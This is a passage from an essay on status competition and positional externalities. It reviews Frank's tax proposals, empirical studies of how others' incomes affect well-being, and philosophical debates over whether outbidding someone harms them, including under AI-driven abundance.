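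A tax is less helpful when people have no alternative to spending their money. In Cooper and García-Peñalosa's model, people can't save, and they divide their money between two goods, one of which confers status. If the government can't tell which one does and taxes both equally, the tax has no effect, because people divide what remains as they did before. Frank's tax depends on people shifting from spending to saving or leisure. In a world without jobs, it couldn't lead anyone to work less, although it might still lead them to save.

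Frank defends taxes on positional externalities against the objection that the state shouldn't reward envy. He argues that many important rewards, such as places at good schools, depend on relative spending even for people who feel no envy. He says that taxing these externalities doesn't endorse envy, just as charging a factory for its waste doesn't endorse pollution. He has also appealed to Mill's harm principle to support such taxes.

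### Many rankings instead of one

In *Assume the Positional*, Kashdan and Klein accept that positional goods are scarce but think Frank exaggerates the case for a tax. They argue that his case rests on shaky assumptions, including that winner-take-all markets are common, that people can't reduce the waste voluntarily, and that leisure and government activity are much less positional than the things he wants to tax. They add that Frank overlooks standard reasons to distrust the expansion of government, and that anyone who proposes coercion must prove it necessary.

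Frank's holiday example is some evidence that leisure is less positional than housing, though it relies on what people say they would choose. He says less about government. Officials may also compete for rank, and a state might spend the revenue on grand buildings instead of hospitals.

Kashdan and Klein also draw an example of a voluntary remedy from Frank's own research. Pay within companies varies less than what workers contribute, which Frank explains partly by rank. Highly productive workers accept less than they could earn elsewhere because they enjoy being near the top. Their less productive colleagues earn more than they contribute, which compensates them for being near the bottom. In effect, the workers at the top buy their rank from those at the bottom, without any tax. This works because workers who don't want to pay for rank can join a different company, but a family that feels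 poor beside its neighbours may find it much harder to move.

Another possible remedy is to create more rankings. The writer Will Wilkinson suggested that people could avoid conflict over status if the number of ways to succeed kept growing. *Class, Flatus, Parties* (Farrell, 2006) discussed this claim and quoted Wilkinson's summary of the critics' objection that no more than ten per cent of people can fit in the top ten per cent. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, Wilkinson imagined being the quarterback of a champion high-school team in a Texas town. A professional player is richer and better at football, but the quarterback never meets him and feels important in his own town.

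In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), the economist Vlad Tarko agrees with Hirsch and Frank that competition for rank becomes more prominent once societies meet people's basic needs. But his results are more hopeful than theirs, because his formal model includes how suppliers respond when the price of a positional good changes. Markets tend to split the worst kinds of positional goods into competing hierarchies, eliminate some of them, and turn the most damaging contests into more beneficial competitions for prestige. He thinks governments often prop up a single hierarchy instead.

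Splitting a contest can greatly reduce the waste. If ten people compete for one prize worth 100, under the same rule as before, each spends 9, so together they waste 90 and each can expect to gain only 1. If five pairs compete for prizes worth 20 each, everyone spends 5 and can expect to gain 5. And if a small contest can matter as much to its contestants as the large one did, as Wilkinson thinks it can, each of the five prizes is worth 100. Everyone then spends 25 and can expect to gain 25. They waste more in total, but five people win something they value as highly as the original prize. Smaller groups also help in Cooper and García-Peñalosa's model, because each person has fewer rivals to be compared with.

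Some contests also help people who aren't in them. In *Some Status Games Are Worth Playing*, Henderson discusses work by the economist Roger Congleton on why some status games do less damage than others. Scientists who compete to cure a disease may care mainly about the credit, but patients benefit whoever wins.

New rankings help much less when people want rank for what it gets them. A chess club can give a man a title, but not a place on the best beach or at the university where employers recruit. People may also value some rankings more than others. If everyone in the Texas town stopped caring about football, the quarterback would lose his status even if he played as well as before. He might also see the professional more often than Wilkinson supposes, at least on a screen. Tarko may well be right that markets create more ways to succeed, but they can also lead people to compare themselves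 with rivals they would never otherwise have known about.

### Status when machines do the work

Some economists expect advanced AI to push much more spending towards status. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that machines will drive down the cost of anything people can measure, and that as people have more of their needs met, they will look less for usefulness and more for status in what they buy. Sellers will then have to manufacture scarcity, perhaps by using cryptographic records to prove that a person rather than a machine made a vase.

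Catalini and colleagues expect human involvement to become a Veblen good, one that people want partly because it is expensive. They think people will pay extra for live theatre and hand-knitted scarves because neither can be mass-produced. A waiter would pour coffee by hand to show the customer that another person was paying attention to her, even though a machine could do it.

This part of their paper is informal and gives no figures for how much people might spend. Imas's warning about the lack of demand data applies here too. Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI can make energy and matter effectively abundant, which Schwitzgebel and others doubt.

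If they are right, much of the money would be income for people who supply their time, and not simply waste. A potter who enjoys her work and has no other job to do may lose nothing by making vases for people who want to impress their friends. But if she would rather spend the afternoon with her children, the buyers' competition uses up hours that no machine can replace. The loss would depend on how many people took such work because they wanted to, and how many because they needed the money to keep up with their own neighbours.

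## What studies find when other people get richer

The models of competition for rank assume that people lose something when others move ahead of them. Economists have tried to measure this loss, and a simple formula makes their results easier to compare. Suppose a person's well-being is

*a* × ln(her income) − *c* × ln(other people's average income),

where the logarithms mean that each doubling of income counts the same. Here *a* is how much her own income matters when other people's stays fixed, and *c* is how much she loses when theirs rises. If *c* is zero, she cares only about what she can buy. If *c* equals *a*, she cares only about how her income compares with theirs, and a rise that everyone shares does her no good.

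### What people say they would choose

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 a year while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. About half chose the first, although prices were the same in both cases and the second income would buy twice as much.

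Moving from the first world to the second doubles a person's income but multiplies everyone else's by eight, which is three doublings. Under the formula, she gains *a* × ln 2 and loses 3*c* × ln 2, so she prefers the first world only if *c* is more than a third of *a*. If the answers were sincere, about half of these people would lose at least a third as much from a doubling of others' incomes as they would gain from a doubling of their own.

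People's answers varied widely between goods. The Overcoming Bias post *Mea Culpa* quotes the main findings of several such surveys. In 1998, Solnick and Hemenway found physical attractiveness and intelligence to be among the most positional goods and holiday time the least positional. In a 2005 survey, they found that health and safety were among the least positional, and that people cared more about rank in pleasant things, such as restaurant meals, than in unpleasant ones, such as dental work.

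The holiday result supports Frank's claim that people work too much to compete over other things. But the 2005 survey also found more positional choices for public goods than for private ones. This supports Kashdan and Klein's doubt that government activity is much less positional than the spending Frank wants to tax.

These surveys show what people say they want, which may differ from what would make their lives better. A man might choose the world where he outearns everyone else over one where he has more money, and regret it after a year.

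### Living near people who earn more

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) used a national survey that interviewed thousands of Americans in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94, and matched each of them to average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income, which puts *c* close to *a*.

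Luttmer had two interviews with the same people, so he could check that the result didn't come just from gloomy people moving to rich areas. The effect was also stronger for people who socialised more with their neighbours, as one would expect if they were comparing themselves with those neighbours. But whatever raises local earnings may also affect happiness in other ways. A new industry might raise some people's pay and also bring traffic and higher rents, which could make a neighbour unhappier without any envy.

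Richer neighbours can also make people happier, for instance by paying for better parks and schools, or by giving them hope of getting richer themselves. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this hope to what drivers feel in a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When one lane starts to move, the drivers stuck in the other cheer up at first, because they expect to move soon. In *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004), Claudia Senik found something like this in Russia during the 1990s. People were more satisfied when others with similar skills and experience earned more, presumably because they took it as a sign of what they might earn themselves.

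### Lottery winners next door

A lottery removes much of the doubt about what extra money causes, because luck decides who gets it. Every week, the Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postcode and gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders who live there. In *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2008) studied both the winners and their neighbors. A postcode has 19 households on average. In a typical winning postcode, about a third of households receive an average of eight months' income, and the others receive nothing.

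The draw also lets researchers estimate what would have happened without the win, at least for the average household, because households near a winner should otherwise be much like households in postcodes that lost.

*The effects of lottery prizes on winners and their neighbours* (2011) found that people who had not entered the lottery spent more on cars if they lived next door to winners. In another version of the paper, quoted by the economist Chris Blattman, a win by an immediate neighbour made a household almost 7 percentage points more likely to buy a car within six months, and made its main car half a year newer on average. The 2008 version found a similar effect on renovations to the outside of houses, which are also easy for neighbours to see.

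Six months later, however, Kuhn and colleagues found no sign that other people's winnings had made the neighbours less happy. The winners weren't any happier either. If a survey can't detect the effect of eight months' income on the people who receive it, it probably can't detect a smaller loss to the family next door. The result rules out a large and lasting drop in the neighbours' happiness, but not a modest one.

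It's also hard to say whether the people who bought the extra cars ended up worse off. A woman might replace her old car because she feels ashamed of it beside her neighbour's new one, or because a ride in the neighbour's car showed her what she was missing. If she gave up a holiday to pay for the replacement, that sounds like a loss in the first case and an ordinary purchase in the second. People without tickets may have felt regret as well as envy, since they knew they would have won if they had entered.

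The evidence of harm is stronger in Canada. Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2020), in *Peers' Income and Financial Distress*, compared the neighbours of people who won different amounts in the lottery, and found that larger prizes led to more borrowing and bankruptcies among the neighbours. Everyone in the comparison lived near a winner, so differences between areas where people do and don't play the lottery can't explain the result.

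*Does Inequality Cause Financial Distress?* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that each extra C$1,000 of prize money raised bankruptcies among close neighbours by 2.4 per cent. If 100 of these neighbours would have gone bankrupt anyway, an extra C$1,000 would add about two bankruptcies, and an extra C$10,000 would add about 24 if the effect stayed proportional. Bankruptcy is rare, so the added risk for any one household was small, and the neighbourhoods averaged only 13 households.

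Agarwal and colleagues found that after larger prizes, the winners' bankrupt neighbours had more valuable houses, cars and motorcycles, but no more cash or pension savings. In the published version, they add that these neighbours had taken on more secured debt, which a lender can recover by seizing something like a house or car, but not more unsecured debt. This suggests that some people borrowed to keep up with the winner in ways that others could see. Envy alone can't explain this, because people can feel envious without spending more.

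In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues from market evidence that many positional externalities impose large, tangible costs on people who can't easily avoid them. The bankruptcies fit this description better than the Dutch cars. In *Expenditure Cascades* (2014), Frank, Adam Seth Levine and Oege Dijk found that American counties where income inequality grew fastest in the 1990s had larger increases in bankruptcy, divorce and long commutes. But a factory closing could increase both inequality and divorce, so the lottery results are much better evidence.

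### When people find out what others earn

Some studies change only what people know about incomes. In California, the pay of state employees is public, and a newspaper had put it on a website. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) emailed a random selection of University of California employees about the site, then surveyed those employees and others a few days later. About 6,400 people replied, roughly one in five of those asked.

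The email doubled the share of employees who used the site, and Card and colleagues found that most of the new users looked up people in their own department. Among employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job, those who got the email were less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and more likely to plan to look for a new job. The email did not make employees paid more than the median any more satisfied. Since many recipients ignored the email, the effect on those who looked up salaries was probably larger than the average difference.

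Card and colleagues found a loss among the workers at the bottom but no matching gain at the top, as there would be if well-being depended only on percentile rank, as the Overcoming Bias model assumes. They also found that rank in pay mattered more than the size of the gap, which suggests that learning how many colleagues earned more hurt the lower-paid workers, even if some of those colleagues earned only slightly more.

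But a worker who sees a colleague's salary also learns about her own prospects. She may discover that her boss undervalues her, or that another employer would pay more. In that case she was already losing money and only learned of it from the website. Looking for a new job might then be a sensible response to useful information.

In *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (2022), Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia separated these effects by telling employees of a large Asian bank about other people's pay. When employees learned that their peers earned 10 per cent more than they had thought, they worked about 9 per cent fewer hours. When they learned the same about their managers, they worked slightly more, perhaps because they hoped to become managers themselves.

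People also mind a gap less if they can see a reason for it. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani hired 378 Indian workers for month-long factory jobs and paid some of them more than their teammates. Workers who earned less than their teammates produced less and came to work less often than workers on the same wage in equally paid teams. This effect disappeared when workers could easily see that their better-paid teammates produced more, so at least part of what looks like envy is a complaint about fairness.

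Something close to a national version of the Californian experiment happened in Norway in 2001, when tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up what others earned. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare richer and poorer Norwegians before and after the change. The gap in happiness between them grew by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. He also checked whether the gap grew more among people with better internet access, and whether it grew in Germany, which had no such change.

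The happiness gap could have widened because richer Norwegians became happier, so it doesn't show that Norwegians became less happy on average. Perez-Truglia thinks some of the effect, but probably not all, came from people revising their view of how their incomes compared with others'. A poorer Norwegian could see how much his neighbours earned, but they could also look up his income and start treating him differently, which would harm him socially even if he felt no envy.

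The rules for searching tax records may matter as much as the incomes in them. From 2014, Norwegians could find out who had looked up their records, and Perez-Truglia told the American Economic Association that this might discourage people from snooping on friends. If so, a government could reduce the harm without making anyone poorer, whereas a tax on large houses would leave some people with less money.

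In *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025) told a representative sample of mid-career Finns how they ranked in income within one of several groups. They found strong evidence that this changed people's satisfaction with their incomes, but weaker effects on their satisfaction with their lives. The Californian study measured only satisfaction with pay and work, so its results may make the total loss seem larger than it is.

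Outside such experiments, people's well-being is more closely related to where they think they rank than to their actual income or education. This is weak evidence that rank matters more, because a cheerful person may rate both her life and her standing highly.

### Gifts of cash in poor villages

Few people in the studies so far were in serious need, but the charity GiveDirectly works where many are. Between 2011 and 2013, it gave money to randomly chosen poor households in western Kenya. According to Haushofer (2019), 503 families received either $404 or $1,525, adjusted for local prices, and researchers compared them with 432 families who received nothing. The smaller amount was at least twice what a household in the area typically consumed in a month. The researchers also followed about 500 families who received nothing but lived in the same villages as recipients.

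In *Your Gain Is My Pain* (2015), Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro reported that people who received no money became less satisfied with their lives when their village as a whole received more. This drop in satisfaction was larger than the rise from receiving the same amount oneself. If that were generally true, giving money to some people in a village could lower the village's overall satisfaction.

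The World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing* notes that The Economist covered the paper a day after the date on it, and that the three researchers soon revised it to mention an earlier trial with similar findings. They later changed the title to *Is Your Gain My Pain?* The effect appeared in life satisfaction but not in measures such as happiness and stress, and it seemed to weaken over time. A person may rate his life lower when his neighbour gets a metal roof, without feeling worse from day to day.

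A much larger trial in the same part of Kenya had a different result. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), by Dennis Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, studied gifts of about $1,000 to households across 653 villages. Recipients spent much of the money locally, so families who received nothing also earned and consumed more, while prices hardly rose. The researchers found no sign that these families' psychological well-being fell. The extra income may have outweighed any envy, or left them with less to envy.

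Comparisons may still explain part of why the gifts help those who receive them. In Zambia, *Does money buy happiness?* found that how poor recipients thought they were compared with other households explained more of the rise in their happiness than their actual consumption did. The researchers randomised the money but not people's opinions of their standing, so recipients may have rated their standing higher because they were happier.

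In *Income Shocks and Adolescent Mental Health* (2013), Sarah Baird, Jacobus de Hoop and Berk Özler studied a trial of payments to schoolgirls in Malawi. Girls in the same areas who received nothing were more distressed while the programme ran, but the effect faded soon after the payments ended. They may have got used to having less, or felt better because the other girls no longer received more. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by studying a gap that lasts for years.

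### The Easterlin paradox

Small-scale studies can't show whether a whole country gains when everyone gets richer. In 1974, the American economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are usually happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans had become much richer since 1946 without becoming clearly happier. If *c* is about as large as *a*, that would explain this Easterlin paradox, because each person would gain from her own raise and lose about as much from everyone else's.

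Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* by comparing people within countries and countries with each other. If one person earns twice as much as another in the same country, both face the same national average income, so in the formula the difference in their well-being depends on *a*. If one country is twice as rich as another, its people typically earn twice as much but also face an average that is twice as high, so the difference between the countries depends on *a* − *c*. If people cared much about how their income compared with others', doubling income should be associated with a much smaller gain in well-being between countries than within them.

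Stevenson and Wolfers found about the same relationship in both cases. Each doubling of income went with about a quarter of a standard deviation more well-being (roughly 0.35 standard deviations per unit of log income). Taken at face value, this puts *c* near zero.

That conclusion is uncertain. People often misreport their incomes in surveys, which makes income seem to matter less within countries than it does. Richer countries also tend to have better hospitals and more honest governments, which makes income seem to matter more between countries. Both problems would hide the effect of comparisons. And if a poor Kenyan compares his life with the American lives he sees on television, having poorer neighbours doesn't protect him from feeling poor.

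Easterlin and his colleagues replied with longer trends in *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (2010). They examined 37 countries over periods of 12 to 34 years and found no significant link between how fast an economy grew and whether its people became happier. Happiness does rise and fall with booms and recessions, and they argue that Stevenson and Wolfers mistook this for a long-run effect. Stevenson and Wolfers noted that Japan, a famous example of the paradox, had changed its survey questions over the years, and that satisfaction rose when they compared only answers to the same question.

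Life satisfaction can stay flat as people get richer for reasons other than comparison with others. Between 1990 and 2010, consumption per person in China grew at least fourfold, but life satisfaction was no higher at the end. Easterlin himself attributes this largely to unemployment and the loss of guaranteed jobs and benefits. People may also come to use the satisfaction scale differently. Alberto Prati and Senik corrected for this in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* by using Americans' memories of how satisfied they had been, and concluded that well-being had risen substantially since the 1950s.

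Later researchers have mostly asked whether money stops making people happier above some level of income. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers, 2023) found that happiness keeps rising with income for most Americans, though among the least happy fifth or so it levels off at about $100,000 a year. This doesn't settle Easterlin's question. An American who earns $300,000 can buy more than one who earns $100,000 and also outranks more people, and either could be making her happier.

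### Would the same losses appear without shortages?

Hirsch expected relative income to matter more as countries grew richer and people met their basic needs. *On relative income and life satisfaction* tested this with data on 101 countries and found that relative income had less effect on life satisfaction in rich countries than in poor ones, while absolute income had more. If that trend continued, abundance would make other people's wealth less damaging.

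The trend may not continue, because even the richest of these countries still has shortages. A Norwegian with a low income may worry about rent or losing his job, and the dissatisfaction with his rank that surveys record may partly be fear of not being able to meet real needs. Studies of neighbours' incomes also don't all agree with the pattern across countries. They tend to find losses in rich Western countries and more mixed effects in poorer ones, where another person's success may give people hope.

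Abundance would probably remove some of the causes these studies mix together, such as competition for houses near good schools. If nobody needed a job, people would no longer learn from a colleague's salary that their employer was underpaying them. But they would also lose a reason to see other people's success as a sign that their own pay might soon rise, and this hope may keep comparisons from hurting more today.

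The size of the gaps in dollars might matter less than it seems. In the formula, a neighbour whose income doubles from $20 million to $40 million harms a woman no more than one whose income doubles from $20,000 to $40,000, although the first gains a thousand times as many dollars. The formula fits incomes that exist today, but nobody knows whether it would hold for incomes that large.

*Does Meeting Expectations of Relative Income Improve Well-Being?* (2026) followed the same black South Africans over several years and compared what they had with what they had expected to have and, separately, with what they thought others had. Meeting or exceeding their own earlier expectations was associated with higher well-being. If expectations rise along with incomes, someone who grew up with abundance might often be disappointed, even if nobody near her had more.

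## Whether outbidding or outranking someone harms them

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill writes that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination "reaps benefit from the loss of others". The losers have wasted their effort and feel disappointed, but society gives them no legal or moral right to be spared this. They can complain only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

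Suppose a man and a woman in a world of abundance both want the last house for sale on a beach. Each already has a comfortable home, good health and anything machines can make. The man bids slightly more and moves in. If he hadn't bid, the woman would have bought the house and been happier there, so on the counterfactual comparative account he has harmed her. Mill may have thought that people who win such contests do no harm, or only that society shouldn't try to prevent that harm.

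In *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, Endörfer (2021) suggests that Mill exempted competitive losses from the harm principle. Saunders (2023) disagrees in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms*. Mill first warns that although only damage to others can justify interference, it does not always do so, because people with legitimate aims often cause "pain or loss to others". He then gives competition as an example. Competition would be a poor example of a harm that society should tolerate if Mill thought the losers suffered no harm.

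Saunders adds that Mill called trade a social act and said the case for free trade didn't rest on the principle of individual liberty. Mill even thought the law could limit how many children people have, because more workers would mean lower wages.

Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, prefer to read Mill as saying that an act harms someone only if it damages an interest they have a right to have respected. They cite a passage where Mill says that people can hurt others without violating their rights, and that public opinion may then punish the offender but the law may not. On this reading, a disappointed candidate suffers no harm, since Mill says she has no right to be spared the disappointment. But this reading fits Mill's paragraph on competition less well than Saunders's does.

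If Saunders is right, Mill judged competition by its harms and benefits, and abundance would change both. Mill supported competition largely because it keeps prices low and because monopoly is worse. The two bidders don't lower the house's price or create more beach. But the woman loses much less than a candidate who needed the job. Saunders describes Mill's ideal society as one where nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody has reason to fear being pushed back by others trying to get ahead. Abundance might end poverty, but two people could still want the same house.

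### Losses through prices

In economics, a pecuniary externality is a loss or gain that reaches third parties only through a change in prices. Endörfer uses the term "market harm" for a severe loss of this kind in a competitive market. In his example, Ann makes her living selling apples until a company opens a stand beside hers with good, cheap pears, and she loses all her customers. He compares her with villagers who suffer liver damage because a drug company dumps toxic waste in their river. Most people think the state should stop the dumping but not the sale of pears.

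The usual explanation is efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In a perfectly competitive market, buyers gain at least as much from a lower price as sellers lose, so Ann's loss doesn't make the market less efficient. The pollution does make it less efficient, because the drug company makes too much of its product when it doesn't pay for the damage.

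Endörfer thinks this explanation leads to a dilemma, which we can set out in five steps:

1. If someone's conduct harms other people, the state has a reason to interfere, though other reasons may outweigh it.
2. A severe loss through prices is as much a harm as any other severe loss.
3. The state should still leave losses through prices alone, because preventing them would make the market less efficient.
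4. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who owns what, people can turn almost any harm into a question of price, with an efficient result.
5. So the state should leave almost any harm alone if people can bargain over it.

Hardly anyone will accept the conclusion, so Endörfer rejects the third step. Without that step, losses like Ann's give the state a reason to interfere, just as pollution does.

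The fourth step comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Endörfer imagines that a corrupt judge gives the drug company a right to pollute. Polluting is worth $500 to the company and a clean river is worth $600 to the villagers, so they pay it $501 to stop. This is efficient, and the villagers now lose only money. In another version, Alice's hobby is breaking legs. Breaking Bob's legs is worth $50 to her and keeping them whole is worth $60 to him, so he pays her $51 not to. Endörfer argues that if efficiency is enough to protect the pear company from the state, it also protects Alice.

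This argument has a gap, because efficiency alone can't explain why Bob has a right to his legs and Ann has no right to her customers. Endörfer notes that the outcome would be just as efficient if the villagers owned the right to a clean river. The state could therefore ban the pollution, or the leg-breaking, without reducing efficiency. But if bargaining cost nothing, the outcome would also be efficient if Ann had a right to her customers, because the pear company could pay her to give it up.

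Endörfer rejects three other defenses of the difference. The first appeals to property rights. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone who invents a cheap way to make lace by machine the day before a rival takes handmade lace to market. The inventor lowers the value of the rival's lace but never touches it, so he seems to infringe no right. Endörfer replies that whether property rights are just depends partly on what they let people do to each other. If Ann starves after losing her business, that is a reason to doubt that the rights that allowed it are just.

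Another defence appeals to consent. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that people who have agreed to play the game, and have profited from it, must accept the results when they lose. Endörfer answers that Ann doesn't consent to ruin by staying in the apple trade, just as the villagers don't consent to pollution by staying in their homes, since leaving would be a burden in both cases. He grants for the sake of argument that people consent to a market if they can expect to gain from it overall. But someone with no savings might starve if she lost, so she may have no good reason to expect a gain.

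The last defence is that a welfare state can compensate the losers. Endörfer objects that taxpayers would then pay for a loss that the company and its customers caused. We wouldn't excuse Alice for breaking Bob's legs because public insurance paid his hospital bill.

All three defences look better when the good is the beach house. The woman won't starve without it, so her loss gives little reason to doubt the rules of property. Either bidder could lose without serious hardship, so both can consent even by Endörfer's demanding test. Endörfer also counts only severe losses as market harms, so the man probably hasn't harmed her in that sense.

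Kogelmann and Carroll agree with Endörfer that none of these defences would exempt losses through prices if such losses were harms, but they deny that they are harms. If every severe loss of welfare were a harm, they argue, Taylor Swift would harm her fans by retiring, and the state would have a reason to force her to keep performing. They find it unacceptable that the state would have such a reason, even if other reasons always outweighed it.

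The Swift example is less decisive for the beach house, because Swift only stops supplying something of her own, while the man takes something that would otherwise have gone to the woman. Purves would probably say that Swift allows a loss rather than causes one.

Kogelmann and Carroll also rely on Feinberg's requirement that a harmful act violate a right. Ann can't have a right to face no competitors, because everyone else would have the same right, and she would violate theirs by opening her own stand. She can't have a right to a successful business either, since the state would have to subsidise it or make people shop there. If she has a right to a job, they think the state has the duty to provide one.

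They reach a similar result using Raz's account, on which harming someone means reducing her options or her ability to choose among them. In normal times, Ann can find other work that suits her. The woman who wanted the beach house has even less to complain about, because abundance leaves her with many good options. On Feinberg's account she suffers no harm either, because two bidders can't both have a right to win.

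But that verdict depends on who has a right to the beach in the first place. If everyone owned it jointly, as Cohen suggested land might have been, the man would need the woman's agreement and not just a higher bid. Neither Feinberg's account nor a moralised baseline can settle whether a market is a fair way to allocate the house.

### What buyers owe each other

In *Market Harms and Market Benefits*, Hayden Wilkinson (2022) asks what individual buyers should do rather than what the state should prevent. He points to the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people. Hoarders, panic buyers and speculators drove up the price of rice until the poorest could no longer afford enough to eat.

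He also estimates the effect of ordinary shopping. If someone spends *S* on a good, she can expect to move about

*A* = *S*/(*e*ₛ + *e*<sub>d</sub>)

from the good's other buyers to its sellers. Here *e*ₛ is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *e*<sub>d</sub> is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. For bananas, *e*ₛ is between 0.2 and 0.4 and *e*<sub>d</sub> is about 0.54, so spending $10 moves between $10.64 and $13.51. This is an average. Most purchases don't change the price at all, but each has a small chance of causing a rise that affects everyone.

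Hayden Wilkinson thinks these transfers matter most between rich and poor. Buying wheat often moves money from poorer consumers to richer producers, while buying quinoa does the reverse, so a shopper who likes both equally should buy quinoa. He doesn't think people must always worry about competition, and he sympathises with the view that it is permissible when the stakes are low, the winner gains about as much as the loser loses, and the loser was trying to do the same to the winner. The two bidders for the house seem to meet all these conditions. The sale also resembles his example of someone buying an apple from a stall that would have sold out anyway, where the seller earns the same amount and a later customer goes without.

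A rush of rich people to the coast would be different, because it would raise prices for everyone who wanted to live there. Since nobody can supply more natural beaches, *e*<sub>s</sub> is 0. If *e*<sub>d</sub> is 0.5, each extra $10 that someone spends on beach property makes the other buyers pay about $20 more.

Kogelmann and Carroll reply that high prices usually attract new suppliers. The price of quinoa rose from $0.25 a pound in 2000 to about $4, then fell to about $0.60 by the end of 2014. High prices also encourage people to find substitutes. Expensive wood, for example, led English industry to develop coal. They accept that a buyer might have good reason to consider her effect on prices if supply couldn't increase, which is the case for beaches.

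Even so, the extra $20 would matter much less if everyone who paid it already had plenty. Hayden Wilkinson estimates that a dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times richer. Under abundance, his argument would be strongest if the people selling land were vastly richer than the people buying it.

### Losses of rank

The man's purchase may also affect someone who never wanted the house. A neighbour who used to own the best house in town might now own the second best. Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, argues that many losses of this kind "appear to meet Mill's test", because they involve tangible costs as well as bad feelings. For example, if some candidates wear expensive suits to job interviews, the others look worse by comparison and must spend more or risk not getting the job.

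In an earlier lecture, *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), Frank looked for such costs in house prices. He and his colleagues compared the earnings of a family at the 95th percentile with those of the median family in a sample of 181 American school districts. Where the ratio between the two was higher by 1, the median house cost about $38,000 more, after allowing for median income and a few other differences.

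For example, the median house in Danville, Indiana, cost more than twice as much as in Mount Vernon, Illinois, though the median income was about $10,000 lower. The ratio of house price to income was 4.6 in Danville and 2.0 in Mount Vernon. Frank thinks that spending by richer families explains the difference. But Danville is also close to Indianapolis, which can make houses expensive whatever the neighbours earn.

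Frank doesn't think harm alone justifies interference. Suppose some people would pay $1,000 in total to wear purple shirts, and others would pay $2,000 not to see them. A ban would prevent more loss than it caused, but Frank still has reasons to oppose it. Being free to choose one's clothes is worth more than wearing any particular shirt, and people who dislike purple may get used to it. For similar reasons, he thinks it may be best to let people cope with purely psychological harm themselves, since intervening might encourage them to complain. But a family that can't afford a house near a decent school is much less likely to adjust than someone who dislikes purple shirts.

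Abundance would weaken this argument for interference. Without competition for schools and jobs, the neighbour with the second-best house would lose little except his pride, and by Frank's reasoning, the state should probably not intervene to protect that. Competition for rank could therefore take up more of people's lives even as Frank's reason for restraining it weakened. His argument would remain as strong only if rank still gave people access to something machines couldn't supply, such as a say in how the town used its beach.

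Will Wilkinson, who defended having many rankings, thinks Frank defines harm too loosely. In a post quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Wilkinson on Side Effects*, he points out that if buying an expensive car harms the neighbours by raising their standards, being good-looking or witty might harm them too. Someone who opens a hot dog stand across the street from another takes some of its business, and a black family that moves into a neighbourhood of white racists makes its neighbours very unhappy. Wilkinson accepts that somebody is hurt in such cases, but he thinks people who call every complaint a harm never ask whether the problem lies in the complainer's reaction.

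Frank can answer that harm doesn't always justify interference, and that racists should deal with their own bad feelings. But his test of tangible cost doesn't exclude every racist complaint. If enough house buyers are racist, the black family's arrival could lower the price of every house on the street. The neighbours would lose money and couldn't easily avoid the loss, but this still wouldn't justify keeping the family out.

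Robin Hanson, the economist who writes Overcoming Bias, replies that there is a clear theoretical reason to let businesses hurt each other by competing, but a less clear one to let people hurt each other by changing what everyone expects. He doesn't rule out taxing such effects, but he asks anyone who proposes a tax to state a principle and apply it consistently, including to activities they like.

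The philosopher Rutger Claassen offers a way to find such a principle in *Externalities as a Basis for Regulation* (2016). He argues that we need a theory of people's basic interests to decide which losses count as harms, and that economists also need one to decide which externalities to regulate. Health is plausibly a basic interest, so the villagers' liver damage counts as a harm, but having white neighbours is not a basic interest. The owner of the hot dog stand might have a complaint if he lost his only means of support, but not if he just sold fewer hot dogs.

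By this test, neither the woman who wanted the beach house nor the neighbour with the second-best house is harmed, since both still have everything basic. But the test seems too lenient in other cases. A thief who steals a painting from someone who has everything else may not affect any of the owner's basic interests, yet it would be odd to say he doesn't harm her. We could add secure possession of one's property to the list of basic interests, but then we would have to decide what people are entitled to own, and Feinberg's account faces the same difficulty.

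### Consent, fair rules and substitutes

Few of these writers would want the state to stop the man from buying the house. If it gave the house to the woman instead, he would go without. But small changes to the story make the sale harder to defend.

The woman chose to bid and knew that she might lose. Suppose instead that she had rented the house for thirty years and had to leave because her landlord sold it to the man. She would never have agreed to compete for it, and Endörfer's point about the villagers would apply to her, since staying in one's home doesn't mean agreeing to lose it. Consent is even harder to find in competition for rank, because people can decline to bid at an auction but can't easily stop others from comparing their houses.

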